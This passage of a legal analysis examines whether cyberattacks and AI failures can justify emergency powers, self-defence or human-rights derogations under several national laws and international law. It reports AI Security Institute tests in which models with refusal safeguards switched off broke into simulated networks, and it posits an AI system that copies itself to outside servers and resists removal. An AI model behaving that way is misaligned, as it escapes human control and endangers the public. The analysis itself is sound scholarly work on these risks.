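Lord Elton pointed out that the damage must be serious but the Act sets no minimum probability, so the definition could cover "a very minor threat of a serious disaster". The phrase "about to occur" does not entirely solve this, because it applies to the emergency and not to the damage. If an emergency is a situation that threatens damage, it may already be occurring while the damage is distant or unlikely. The urgency condition helps, since ministers must still explain why new rules cannot wait.

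### The United States

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause. The International Law Association groups the United States with Canada and Japan as states that either have no such clause or do not let the government suspend constitutional rights. Their governments can still declare emergencies, which may justify tighter limits on some rights, but the rights stay in force.

The main exception in the United States concerns habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner can make the government justify the detention to a judge. Under the Suspension Clause in Article I, the government may not suspend habeas corpus "unless when in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it". The test therefore depends on the cause of the crisis as well as on whether suspension is necessary. An earthquake or an epidemic does not meet it, and a runaway AI system would not either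 unless a court were willing to call that a rebellion or an invasion.

At the other extreme, the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 authorises the president to declare a national emergency but does not define one. A Senate committee removed a proposed test from the bill because it thought the conditions belonged in the statutes that grant particular powers. A declaration makes those powers available, and the president must specify which ones he intends to use.

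Some of those statutes do set their own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for many US sanctions, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. One of the laws behind the 2019 border-wall emergency applies only if the emergency "requires use of the armed forces". A president could therefore easily declare an emergency over an AI system, but the declaration would be useful only if Congress had already granted a relevant power and the facts met any conditions attached to it.

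### The same failure under different laws

Suppose a country's hospitals and pharmacies rely on an AI system to order and distribute medicines. The system develops a fault, and engineers switch it off within hours. But staff need eight days to organise deliveries by hand, and thirty patients die in the meantime. Nobody attacked the system, no equipment is damaged and there is no unrest.

This would not be an emergency under North Macedonia's Article 125, because it is neither a natural disaster nor an epidemic. It probably would be one under the British Act, because people have died and health services have been disrupted across at least a region. Ministers would still have to show that they urgently needed a new power, such as the power to make private wholesalers share their stocks.

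South Africa's "other public emergency" could include such a failure, but thirty deaths may not threaten the life of the nation, and peace and order would not need to be restored. In the United States, the failure would not satisfy the Suspension Clause. The president could declare a national emergency, but could not use the 1977 economic powers if the fault arose within the country. Egypt's Article 154 sets no factual test for declaring an emergency.

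The failure would almost certainly not qualify in Slovenia either, because it was not severe enough to threaten the existence of the state. It might eventually have become so if it had spread to payments, policing and the power supply and lasted for months. More harm would not make it meet North Macedonia's test, which requires a natural disaster or an epidemic.

### Certainty and coverage

The argument for listing causes is that a list limits what a government can claim is an emergency. *COVID and Constitutionalism in North Macedonia* argues that constitutions should set the conditions for emergency powers as precisely as possible. Judges and the public can usually tell whether there has been an earthquake, but they may reasonably disagree about whether the state's existence is in danger.

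But governments sometimes use emergency powers for crises that the list leaves out. Liberian officials, for example, interpreted their clause on war and unrest to cover health crises. Such loose interpretations remove much of the certainty that justified having a list.

Baroness Scotland argued for a broad definition because future emergencies may be "perhaps not even imaginable at present". But breadth gives ministers more discretion, and Parliament did limit it in places. The 1920 law that the Civil Contingencies Act replaced covered threats to transport and to supplies of food, water, fuel and light. The draft bill of 2003 went much further, and *The Civil Contingencies Bill*, a critique by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, objected that it extended to the country's "political, administrative or economic stability". That wording might have let ministers treat a threat to their own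 hold on power as an emergency. The government dropped it on the advice of a parliamentary committee (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 July 2004 vol 663 cc603-54*, 2004). Whether vague wording leads governments to claim more emergencies is an empirical question.

The closed list of harms was meant as a compromise. According to TheyWorkForYou's record, Mactaggart argued that it left ministers less discretion than the 1920 law, but she also said it had to be as inclusive as possible because only listed harms would count. That helps explain why the list includes something as ordinary as damage to property, which another committee member called the least well defined item.

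Ministers can also add to the list. According to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, this power is for cases where a new system becomes so essential that its disruption would justify emergency powers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the change first, and Heald pointed out that this might be impossible if an emergency prevented them from meeting. The power covers only disruptions of a supply, system, facility or service, so ministers could use it to add the disruption of an AI service on which the country had come to depend, but not the arrival of a dangerous new AI capability.

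## When is a cyberattack an armed attack?

War and invasion are among the most common grounds for emergency powers, so a government hit by a major cyberattack may want to call it an act of war. That raises two legal questions. The first is whether the cyberattack is an armed attack under international law, meaning a use of force grave enough that the victim state may use force in self-defence. The second is whether the country's own constitution allows a state of war or defence in response, which would change who holds power at home.

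Dacar warns against confusing an armed conflict in the international sense with a constitutional state of war, although countries usually declare a state of war because of such a conflict. France invoked self-defence when it intervened in Syria against the armed group Islamic State (Daesh). But after the Paris attacks of November 2015, it declared an emergency at home under a 1955 statute, not under the state of siege in its constitution.

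### The threshold for self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations", but the Charter does not define "armed attack".

Most of the definition of an armed attack comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It argued that it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours because Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels there. The judges distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from lesser forms, which are illegal but do not justify force in reply. The distinction depends on an operation's "scale and effects". The judges held that sending weapons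 to foreign rebels was not an armed attack and that a minor border incident would not be one either.

The United States still rejects this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, if the response is necessary and proportionate. No other state has publicly taken that view of cyber operations, according to *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of what states have said about force in cyberspace.

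The Nicaragua test does not depend on the weapon, so lawyers have been able to apply it to software. The best-known attempt is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (Schmitt, ed., 2017), written by a group of experts convened by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. Under its Rule 71, whether a cyber operation is an armed attack depends on its scale and effects. The manual is not binding, but many governments have since adopted the same approach.

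Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a destructive cyberattack. It broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed, which set back the country's nuclear programme. Many observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Even so, Dacar says only that it "arguably approached" the threshold of an armed attack, and Iran did not respond with military force. France noted in 2019 that no state had classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. The threshold for cyberattacks is therefore based on what governments say they would do, with almost no state practice to support it.

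### Disruption without destruction

Governments broadly agree that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if it kills people or destroys property on the scale of a conventional attack. They disagree about whether an operation qualifies if it shuts down essential services but leaves the equipment intact. CCDCOE's *Self-defence* collects many national positions, and Slovenia has since published its own.

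| State | What could be an armed attack | Is disruption alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (2021) | An operation that severely damages or disables critical infrastructure or state functions | Possibly |
| Italy (2021) | Effects comparable to a conventional attack, including disruption of critical infrastructure | Possibly |
| Singapore (2021) | Death, injury or damage or, in limited circumstances, a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure | Possibly |
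| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage | Possibly |
| Ireland (2023) | Effects comparable to a conventional attack, conceivably through loss of function alone | Only in exceptional cases |
| Netherlands (2019) | Consequences comparable to a conventional attack | No international consensus |
| Switzerland (2021) | Death or serious injury, or extensive material damage | Not mentioned |
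| Poland (2022) | Death or injury, or damage to property of significant value | Not mentioned |
| United Kingdom (2018) | Death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack | Not mentioned |
| Slovenia (2026) | Serious injury or death of a number of people, or significant damage to property | Not mentioned |

The last four positions may be less strict than they look, because they describe operations that would qualify without ruling out all others. The French position is stricter than a quick reading suggests, because its example of an attack that paralyses much of the country also mentions "numerous victims".

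Slovenia's national position, the newest in this group, dates from 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which reports on a CCDCOE survey. Slovenia accepts that an operation with only non-physical effects may sometimes be a use of force, but all its examples of armed attacks involve casualties or physical damage, such as an air-traffic control failure that causes a crash. So it may regard a purely disruptive attack as illegal force without allowing the victim to use force in reply.

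These documents represent a minority of the world's governments. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts 37 states with published positions. The often-quoted figure of more than 100 includes states covered only by joint African Union or European Union texts. India has asked for a common understanding of when a cyberattack would justify self-defence, according to EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy. China has warned that too much emphasis on the law on the use of force could make cyberspace less stable.

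Negotiations have not settled the matter either. According to an August 2026 opinion article in The National, a UAE newspaper, a UN working group dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force before finishing five years of talks in July 2025. At the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), held by the UN body that replaced the working group, Switzerland spoke for 33 states and listed self-defence among the subjects that still need discussion.

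The opinion article argues that only death, injury or substantial physical destruction could justify a military response, because a looser rule would give powerful states more excuses to use force. But it also puts the 2015 cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in the same category as Stuxnet, although their main effect was a blackout. Even a supporter of the strict rule evidently finds it hard to treat the loss of a power grid as a mere inconvenience.

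#### Indirect deaths and repeated attacks

A cyberattack can also kill people without causing physical damage. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* analyses a hypothetical case in which ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, disables 30 per cent of a country's hospitals for three days. Two patients die while being moved elsewhere, and investigators cannot tell whether prompt treatment would have saved them. It concludes that the operation was probably not even a use of force, because there was no direct physical damage, two deaths might be too few, and the link between the attack and the deaths was indirect.

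Germany takes a wider view of the last point. Its 2021 position counts injury and death "including as an indirect effect". On that view, a patient who dies because a cyberattack cut the hospital's power is as relevant as one killed by an explosion.

A related dispute is whether a series of smaller cyberattacks can together count as an armed attack. France, Singapore and Slovenia would add up their effects, so a campaign could qualify even if no single operation did. The article in The National objects that no court has endorsed this approach. AI may make the dispute more pressing, since AI agents could run many intrusions at once. *The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges* (Lubin and O. Y., 2026) argues that international law must adapt to the cumulative injury from AI-enabled ransomware campaigns.

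### Why the attacker's identity matters

A state that wants to defend itself by force needs to know whom to act against. The Netherlands requires "adequate proof of the origin or source of the attack" and convincing proof of who was responsible. Such proof is often hard to get, because attackers can route an operation through computers in several countries or hire criminals to carry it out.

Technical evidence is only part of the proof. Slovenia's paper distinguishes technical attribution, which traces the malware and the methods, from legal attribution, which connects the conduct to a state. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and agencies, and for those of private groups acting under its direction or control. Courts disagree about how much control is necessary. In the *Nicaragua* case, the judges required "effective control" of the particular operations, and paying or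 equipping a group was not enough. The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control".

#### A criminal group

Governments disagree about whether criminals working for themselves can commit an armed attack. Brazil says that only a state, or a group acting for one, can do so, and that an equally harmful operation by anyone else would be a serious crime. France takes much the same position but treats Islamic State as an exception because it resembled a state. Germany, Denmark and Poland accept that non-state groups can commit armed attacks, and Germany cites al-Qaeda and Islamic State as examples.

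A ransomware gang that wants money is very different from those organisations. But the German and Polish positions do not require a political motive, so a gang that caused enough deaths could in principle qualify. A government would probably still treat the attack as a police matter, especially if the gang's host country was willing to arrest its members.

In Slovenia's view, a state that knows, or should know, that a harmful cyber operation is coming from its territory must take feasible steps to stop or limit it. A state that fails to do so breaks international law, but that failure does not turn a gang's operation into an armed attack by the state.

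#### An AI system that nobody directs

The published positions assume that a state or group is behind the operation. If an army unit launched AI agents that exceeded their instructions, the unit's state would probably still be responsible, though no court has yet decided such a case. International law already holds states responsible for officials who exceed their authority, and it would be strange if using software instead removed that responsibility.

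An armed attack would be hard to establish under any of these positions if no one had directed the AI system, because there would be no attacker to defend against. That could change if a state adopted the operation as its own, for example by publicly embracing it and helping it continue.

A victim state would have other options, including a plea of necessity. Slovenia's paper describes this plea as excusing conduct that would otherwise break international law if the conduct is the only way to protect an essential interest, such as the electricity grid, from a grave and imminent danger. The paper does not make identifying the attacker a condition. A state might therefore justify disabling foreign servers from which an AI system was operating, as long as this did not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

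### When can a state of defence begin?

A country's domestic wartime powers depend on the wording of its constitution, so a finding that it has suffered an armed attack does not by itself activate them.

Article 115a of the German constitution, the Basic Law, allows a state of defence only when the country's territory is under attack "by armed force" or such an attack is imminent. The federal government must apply for the state of defence. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, then decides by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and the Bundesrat, which represents the regional governments, must consent.

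Whether malware can be "armed force" is uncertain. The German word, *Waffengewalt*, literally means force of weapons. One argument for a broad reading is that Germany already accepts that cyber operations can be armed attacks under the UN Charter. It would be odd if Germany could lawfully use force abroad in response to such an attack but could not declare a state of defence.

There are also good reasons for a narrow reading. The Basic Law does not use the phrase *bewaffneter Angriff*, or armed attack, which appears in the German version of Article 51. A court might also hesitate to stretch the Basic Law's wording because a state of defence has drastic effects at home. Command of the armed forces passes to the chancellor, and elections that fall due are postponed.

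The dispute could matter before any vote took place. If an attack by armed force leaves the federal authorities unable to decide at once, Article 115a treats the state of defence as having begun when the attack did. A cyberattack that cut off the government's communications might trigger this rule, but only if it counted as armed force.

Article 80a provides for an earlier stage, the "state of tension", which makes certain defence laws available. The Basic Law does not define tension, but Dacar describes it as a precaution for when armed conflict appears imminent. The Bundestag must again agree by two-thirds of the votes cast, but it does not have to find that anyone has used armed force. It can also approve the use of particular defence laws without declaring a state of tension. Article 80a therefore suits a cyberattack that looks like preparation for an invasion better than Article 115a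 does, but it would not suit an attack by ordinary criminals, however costly.

Croatia's constitution allows restrictions on some rights during a state of war, but also during an imminent threat to the country's "independence and unity". The second ground depends on the effect of an attack and does not mention armed force. A Croatian government would therefore need to show that a cyberattack endangered the country's independence or unity, but not that malware is a weapon. A long power cut might not be enough to meet this test.

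### "Enemy attack" in American state constitutions

Some of the most specific attack clauses are in American state constitutions. During the Cold War, the federal government circulated a model clause on continuity of government, and 35 state constitutions contain a version of it. The typical clause applies to emergencies resulting from "enemy attack". Its drafters had nuclear war in mind, so it lets the state legislature provide for temporary successors if officials become unavailable.

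*In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) considers how these clauses might apply if someone used AI to disrupt infrastructure or otherwise throw a state into disorder. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, so courts have not settled which events trigger them or what powers they confer. Frazier argues that scholars should work out the answers now, rather than during a crisis. He also hopes states will amend the clauses to make them clearer.

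His method comes from the New Haven School, which gives openly stated policy goals a large role in legal interpretation. This could favour a broad reading, because if the goal is to keep a state government working, it matters little whether a bomb or an AI system has disabled it. A judge who started from the text would ask who the enemy was. The word "enemy" fits a hostile state well, a criminal gang less well, and an AI system acting alone hardly at all.

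Amending the constitution would avoid the problem. In 2019, voters in Washington State added "catastrophic incidents" to a clause of the state constitution that had covered only enemy attack. The change suggests that lawmakers there did not want to rely on a broad reading of "enemy attack".

### Applying the tests to Cases A1 and A2

#### Case A1

In Case A1, payments and power fail for nine days and forty people die in hospitals, but nothing is destroyed and the attacker is unknown.

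The first step is to assess gravity. Under Norway's or Italy's approach, the loss of payments and power could be enough by itself. Singapore's example is harder to satisfy, because a nine-day outage is sustained but perhaps not long-term. The deaths could also establish gravity. Poland and Switzerland treat death as a relevant harm even without property damage, and forty deaths are much harder to dismiss than the two in the CCDCOE scenario. Lawyers would disagree about whether indirect deaths count fully and whether forty deaths in a country of ten million are comparable to a conventional armed attack.

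The second step is to identify the attacker, and the claim fails here for now. Brazil and France could not call the outage an armed attack until someone had connected it to a state. Germany and Poland could accept a non-state attacker, but they would still need to know that the attack came from abroad, because an armed attack in international law must cross a border. A government that wanted to add several intrusions together would face the same obstacle. Singapore, for example, requires that the intrusions come from one actor or from attackers working together.

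The constitutional question is separate. A German state of defence is unlikely in A1, because the attack damaged nothing and no one can show that a foreign power was responsible. The Bundestag could still declare a state of tension if it believed the outage was a prelude to war. An American state legislature would struggle to call the outage an enemy attack when no enemy has been identified. It might not need the clause if its officials could still work.

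#### Case A2

In Case A2, the attack also destroys transformers, and the attacker is an identified foreign state. This is close to Denmark's example of interference with a power station that causes serious physical damage. It would probably count as an armed attack under most of the published positions.

States could still disagree about whether this was an armed attack. The number of transformers would matter because the threshold depends on scale, and the loss of a few quickly replaced units might look more like a minor border incident. The accused state might also blame private hackers. The victim state would then have to prove that the accused state controlled them, or argue that a non-state group can commit an armed attack.

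Even after a clear armed attack, the German constitution would require two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag for a state of defence. The destroyed transformers make it easier to describe the malware as a weapon, but members might reasonably vote against a state of defence if the attack was over and the ordinary authorities were coping.

If investigators traced A1 to a foreign state, the main obstacle to self-defence would disappear, but the dispute about disruption and indirect deaths would remain. If the attacker in A2 were unknown, the damage would still largely settle whether the attack was grave enough, but the victim would have no one it could lawfully use force against.

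## Can a cyberattack that destroys nothing be an emergency?

A government that cannot show an armed attack may still be able to declare an ordinary state of emergency. In the two best-known cases, Estonia went through weeks of cyberattacks in 2007 without declaring an emergency, while Costa Rica declared one in 2022 after ransomware disabled its tax and customs systems.

### Estonia, 2007

In late April 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and then several weeks of cyberattacks on government bodies, banks and news outlets. The attackers, whom many observers link to Russia, mostly flooded servers with so much traffic that ordinary users could not get through. Dacar ranks the attacks among the most sophisticated recorded until then, but they killed no one and destroyed nothing physical. Estonia's own computer-security staff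 handled them with help from abroad.

The constitution may partly explain why Estonia did not declare an emergency. Article 129 allows a state of emergency only for a threat to the constitutional order, and a flood of traffic to bank websites is hard to describe as one. The government can also declare a milder "emergency situation" for a natural disaster, a catastrophe or an infectious disease. Weeks of disruption might have counted as a catastrophe, but the extra powers would not have restored the websites.

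### Costa Rica, 2022

The Costa Rican attack began at the finance ministry on 12 April 2022 and spread to nearly 30 institutions. The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reports that it crippled tax and customs platforms and took down one town's energy supplier. A union of exporters put its members' losses at $200 million. The hackers, from a criminal group called Conti, reportedly wanted a ransom of $10 million and wrote that their purpose was "to earn money".

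President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay. On 21 April his government issued a directive on cybersecurity in public bodies, but he did not declare an emergency. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared one on 8 May, his first day in office. More institutions had been attacked by then, but the two presidents' different responses suggest that the declaration was partly a political choice.

The decree's official number is 43542-MP-MICITT, which also appears in *Resumen Gacetario N° 3932* (PGR, 2022), a gazette summary by the state's legal office. The Record, relying on a local outlet, printed it as 42542. The decree took effect on 11 May, when the official gazette, La Gaceta (2022), published the full text.

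#### The legal basis

Chaves and his ministers relied on the National Emergencies and Risk Prevention Act of 2006, known as Law 8488. Article 29 lets the executive declare a national emergency over a public calamity, natural or man-made, that ordinary administrative powers cannot control. The law's constitutional basis is Article 180, which allows the government to depart from the approved budget in cases of war, internal disturbance or public calamity.

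Law 8488 defines a disaster as something of natural, technological or human origin that severely disrupts the normal functioning of a community, for example through loss of life or of collective property. The decree applied this wording to something narrower, the normal functioning of the computer systems that collect taxes. To link those systems to the community, it treated the public finances as property of the whole community and also cited the danger to people's private data.

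The drafters also had to satisfy the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the supreme court that reviews laws and decrees. The Chamber interprets the emergency clause narrowly. In the rulings quoted in the decree, it requires an event that is unforeseeable, or foreseeable but unavoidable. A problem that is urgent only because officials handled it badly does not qualify. An earthquake easily meets this test, but a cyberattack that succeeded because ministries had neglected their security might not. The drafters answered that cyberattacks may be foreseeable in general, but that nobody can know the scale, technology or strategy of a particular one. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because the details of most burglaries are just as hard to foresee.

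It is unclear whether anyone challenged the decree in court, but such challenges are possible. The president of a medical specialists' union brought a constitutional action against another emergency decree, from 2024, about a shortage of specialist doctors (PGR, 2026).

#### What it allowed and how long it lasted

The decree put the president's office in charge of the response and authorised public bodies to contribute to the National Emergency Fund. It also allowed faster administrative procedures, but required accounts to be submitted to the state's auditors afterwards. The Costa Rica News reported in *Costa Rican Emergencies Commission With Green Light* that the national emergencies commission could now plan the recovery and allocate money to the affected institutions. Any measure had to address harm clearly caused by the attack.

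The decree did not suspend any constitutional rights. In Costa Rica, suspending rights requires a two-thirds vote of the Legislative Assembly, under a different article of the constitution.

The attacks continued after the declaration, and later in May hackers struck the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals. By October the fund had restored its essential systems, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rican Social Security Fund Fully Recovers After Cyber-Attack* (2022), and its general manager said that staff had kept the fund operating throughout.

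The emergency had no fixed end date. Under Article 6 of the decree, the executive ends it once the response, rehabilitation and reconstruction are complete, the purposes in Article 2 have been achieved, and the emergencies commission agrees. Those purposes include preventing new attacks, which is never finished. It is also unclear whether the executive formally ended the emergency. A later decree from the science ministry, MICITT, sets rules for distributing cybersecurity help paid for with $25 million from the United States. That decree refers to a technical report of March 2024 and still cites the emergency decree as part of its legal basis. The government was evidently still using the emergency decree almost two years after the attack, though the citation does not prove that the emergency was still in force.

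#### Why the two countries differed

Dacar attributes the contrast to growing digital dependence. In his view, computer systems were critical in 2007 but not yet embedded in every part of government and daily life, so governments are more likely to declare emergencies over cyberattacks now. This is plausible as a general trend, but it fits Estonia poorly. The country was already unusually digital and had let people vote online in a parliamentary election a few weeks before the attacks.

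Differences in law and practical need explain at least as much. Costa Rica's law allowed the government to declare an emergency over man-made calamities, and a declaration released money that the government wanted. Estonia's main legal test for an emergency was stricter, and its government had less to gain from declaring one.

### What American declarations unlock

Dacar calls Costa Rica's declaration the first known national emergency over a cyberattack. The United States had declared a national emergency in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad in general, rather than a particular attack. President Obama based it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

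The 2015 emergency allows the government to freeze the American assets of people responsible for significant cyberattacks and to bar Americans from doing business with them. The Obama administration first used it in December 2016, against Russian intelligence agencies and several individuals. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing this one, though it has changed nothing for most Americans. In Case A1, the government would have nobody to sanction because the attacker is unknown.

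State and local emergency declarations are more practical. Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026) reports that American state and local governments are more likely to face ransomware than almost any other major emergency, and several have used emergency law to respond to attacks.

Malware struck Suisun City, a Californian community of about 30,000 people, at around 5:45 a.m. on 7 August 2026 (TechSpot, *A California city just declared an emergency*, 2026). It disrupted the routing of 911 calls and the dispatch of police and fire crews, and the city declared an emergency the next day (CBS News, *Northern California city declares emergency after malware disrupts 911, public safety systems*, 2026). California law expressly lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes of a local emergency. Declaring one lets a city ask its neighbours for help and issue orders to protect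 life and property, including curfews.

In October 2026, a cyber incident disrupted telephones in North Platte and Lincoln County, Nebraska, and closed county offices, but the 911 service kept working. The governor signed an emergency proclamation (KFAB, *Nebraska Governor Signs Emergency Proclamation After Cyber Security Incident*, 2026) and authorised National Guard cyber specialists to help (DysruptionHub, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*, 2026).

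Winona County, Minnesota, suffered cyberattacks in January and April 2026, but the governor authorised state disaster aid for the recovery costs only around the start of December (MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026)). By then the county could not have needed exceptional powers to stop the attacks.

| Place and year | Main thing unlocked | Did it suspend constitutional rights? |
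|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Money, faster procedures and central coordination | No |
| United States, 2015 | Sanctions on foreign attackers | No |
| Suisun City, 2026 | Outside help and the power to issue local orders | No |
| Nebraska, 2026 | National Guard cyber specialists | No |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Money for recovery costs | No |

These declarations are therefore poor precedents for a government that wants to detain people or suspend constitutional rights after a cyberattack. They show that officials will call a cyberattack an emergency or a disaster when doing so gives them money, staff or the power to impose sanctions. None of the declarations required a finding that the life of the nation was in danger.

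### Dacar's threshold

Dacar argues that a cyberattack can justify a state of emergency if it causes systemic disruption as severe as a conventional emergency. He would exclude data breaches, temporary outages and ransomware attacks on single institutions, but include an attack that paralysed the power grid, the banks, the emergency services or military communications so badly that the state could no longer function effectively. He writes that it would be illogical to deny such a state the legal tools it has used in other crises.

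The comparison with conventional emergencies is sensible, since people who lose power and medical care are in much the same danger whether the cause is a storm or malware. But Dacar's precedents do not meet his threshold. Estonia's government never lost the ability to function. The attack on Costa Rica did far more damage to the administration, but hospitals kept working, and so did electricity suppliers, except in one town. Costa Rica's government declared an emergency without systemic collapse, under a law that set a lower threshold than Dacar's.

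The threshold for declaring an emergency should arguably depend on what the declaration allows. Requiring near-collapse would be excessive if the declaration lets a county receive disaster money, but it seems reasonable if the declaration lets the police search homes without a judge's permission.

Dacar also compares a catastrophic cyberattack with the attacks that led to the French emergency of 2015. He argues that the same reasoning could apply if a cyberattack caused as much disruption or more. But severity was only part of the French reasoning. The government wanted house searches and curfews to stop people inside the country from attacking again. Those powers would do little against an unidentified hacker, who may well be abroad, and nothing to restart a payment system. Dacar says that emergency powers are legitimate only where the normal legal framework is inadequate, but his examples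 show only how bad an attack might be, not which powers a government would lack.

### A threat that never ends

He warns that exceptional powers may become normal if governments declare emergencies over cyber threats without clear limits, because these threats, unlike wars or natural disasters, are "ongoing, evolving and often persistent". He cites Hungary, where the government moved from a pandemic emergency to one based on the war in Ukraine.

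The evidence on persistence supports him. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected a record increase in incidents. The American emergency of 2015 has lasted more than a decade, and the Costa Rican decree made the end of the emergency depend partly on preventing future attacks.

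But the contrast with natural disasters is overstated, because hurricanes also return every year. Governments avoid a permanent hurricane emergency by declaring a separate emergency for each storm, and they could do the same for each cyberattack. Minnesota's aid was for the costs of two past attacks, so its purpose was limited from the start. The danger Dacar describes is greatest when a declaration covers cyber threats in general, because no event can then mark its end.

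International law is only a partial remedy, because European judges do not require an emergency to be temporary. They would be more likely to ask whether a particular measure was still necessary.

### What the AI Security Institute's test adds

Case A assumes that AI agents can break into important systems and keep them out of action. There is now good evidence that they can break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had the network's security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in.

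Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's tests.

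The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

For Case A, the test makes the initial break-in realistic and suggests that it could be cheap enough to repeat against many targets. It is weaker evidence for the nine-day outage, because engineers at a real bank or grid operator would notice the failure and fight back, and because the test simulated an ordinary company network rather than a power-control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, which is closer to a power-control system, in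 3 of 10 tries. That was also a simulation, and neither test measured the effect on hospitals or the public, on which the legal question depends.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that outside the laboratory, the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that they all exploited known weaknesses. This could matter in a legal system like Costa Rica's, where the test is whether the event was unavoidable. The more clearly experts have warned about a weakness, the harder it is for a government that left it unfixed to call the resulting attack a calamity beyond its control.

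### Case A1 under the treaty conditions

In Case A1, an outage lasts nine days and forty people die. To derogate from a human-rights treaty in response, the government would have to show that the danger was actual or imminent, affected the whole nation, threatened the organised life of the community and went beyond what normal measures could handle.

The danger is actual while the systems are down. Once they are running again, the government would need evidence that another attack might come. Because the attacker is anonymous, nobody can rule out a second attack, but the government also cannot point to a hostile organisation with a declared purpose, as Britain could in 2001.

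The effects are also wide enough. The power failure was only regional, but a failure of the payment system would affect nearly everyone in the country.

The threat to organised life is less certain, but the government would probably succeed on this point too. People could not reliably buy food, heat their homes or get hospital treatment. The judges in *Lawless* accepted an emergency that disrupted daily life much less. By the ninth day, the outage would arguably threaten both the population's physical safety and the basic functioning of institutions. Either threat would satisfy that part of the Siracusa Principles.

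This analysis doesn't change because the attack destroyed nothing, since the treaty conditions do not mention physical damage. They also do not require a known attacker or a direct link between the malware and each death. The answer would be much the same for Case A2, where transformers were wrecked.

The government would have the most difficulty showing that normal measures were plainly inadequate. It might want to ration fuel, send generators to hospitals, make banks extend credit or impose a night-time curfew in places without street lighting. Human-rights treaties generally allow such proportionate limits without a derogation, as they do after a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. The government would need a derogation to detain people without trial, but detaining them would not restore the power supply.

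So A1 as it stands is a borderline case, and a derogation would probably be hard to justify. The answers below are estimates because the case law sets no numerical thresholds.

| Change to Case A1 | Would it justify a derogation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The systems return after six hours | No | The danger passes before exceptional measures could help |
| Nobody dies | Less likely than in A1 | There is less evidence of a threat to physical safety |
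| Four thousand people die | More likely, but not certain | The threat is beyond dispute, but normal powers might still be enough |
| Only one city loses power, and payments work | Probably not | The effects may not reach the nation as a whole |
| The outage is nationwide and lasts six weeks | Probably | Courts, police and food supplies may no longer function under normal rules |
| The systems return, but another attack is feared | Only with good evidence | A merely possible attack is not imminent |

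How long the disruption lasts matters most, because it affects both the harm and whether normal measures are enough. Hospitals can run on generators for a while, and shops can accept cash until it runs out. After several weeks, even the courts might be unable to sit in the worst-hit areas. The authorities might then have no way to bring everyone they arrested before a judge within the few days that the treaties normally allow. A derogation limited to that delay would address a problem that ordinary limits on rights could not solve.

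More deaths make the danger more serious, but they don't necessarily mean that the government lacks a power it needs. A wider outage likewise affects more people, but it also leaves fewer unaffected regions to send generators, staff and supplies.

An outage on this scale could count as an emergency much earlier under domestic law. It would meet the definition in the British Civil Contingencies Act within a day or two, because it disrupts health services and supplies of money and energy. Ministers who urgently needed new rules, for example to requisition generators, could then make them without derogating from any treaty.

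## Is losing control of an AI system a disaster in law?

Case B has no attacker. In B1, an AI system copies itself to outside servers and resists removal, and in B2 it also disrupts telephone and internet service nationwide. Clauses about wars and rebellions fit such events badly, so a government seeking emergency powers would probably have to argue that it faced a disaster or a serious accident.

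### Degrees of loss of control

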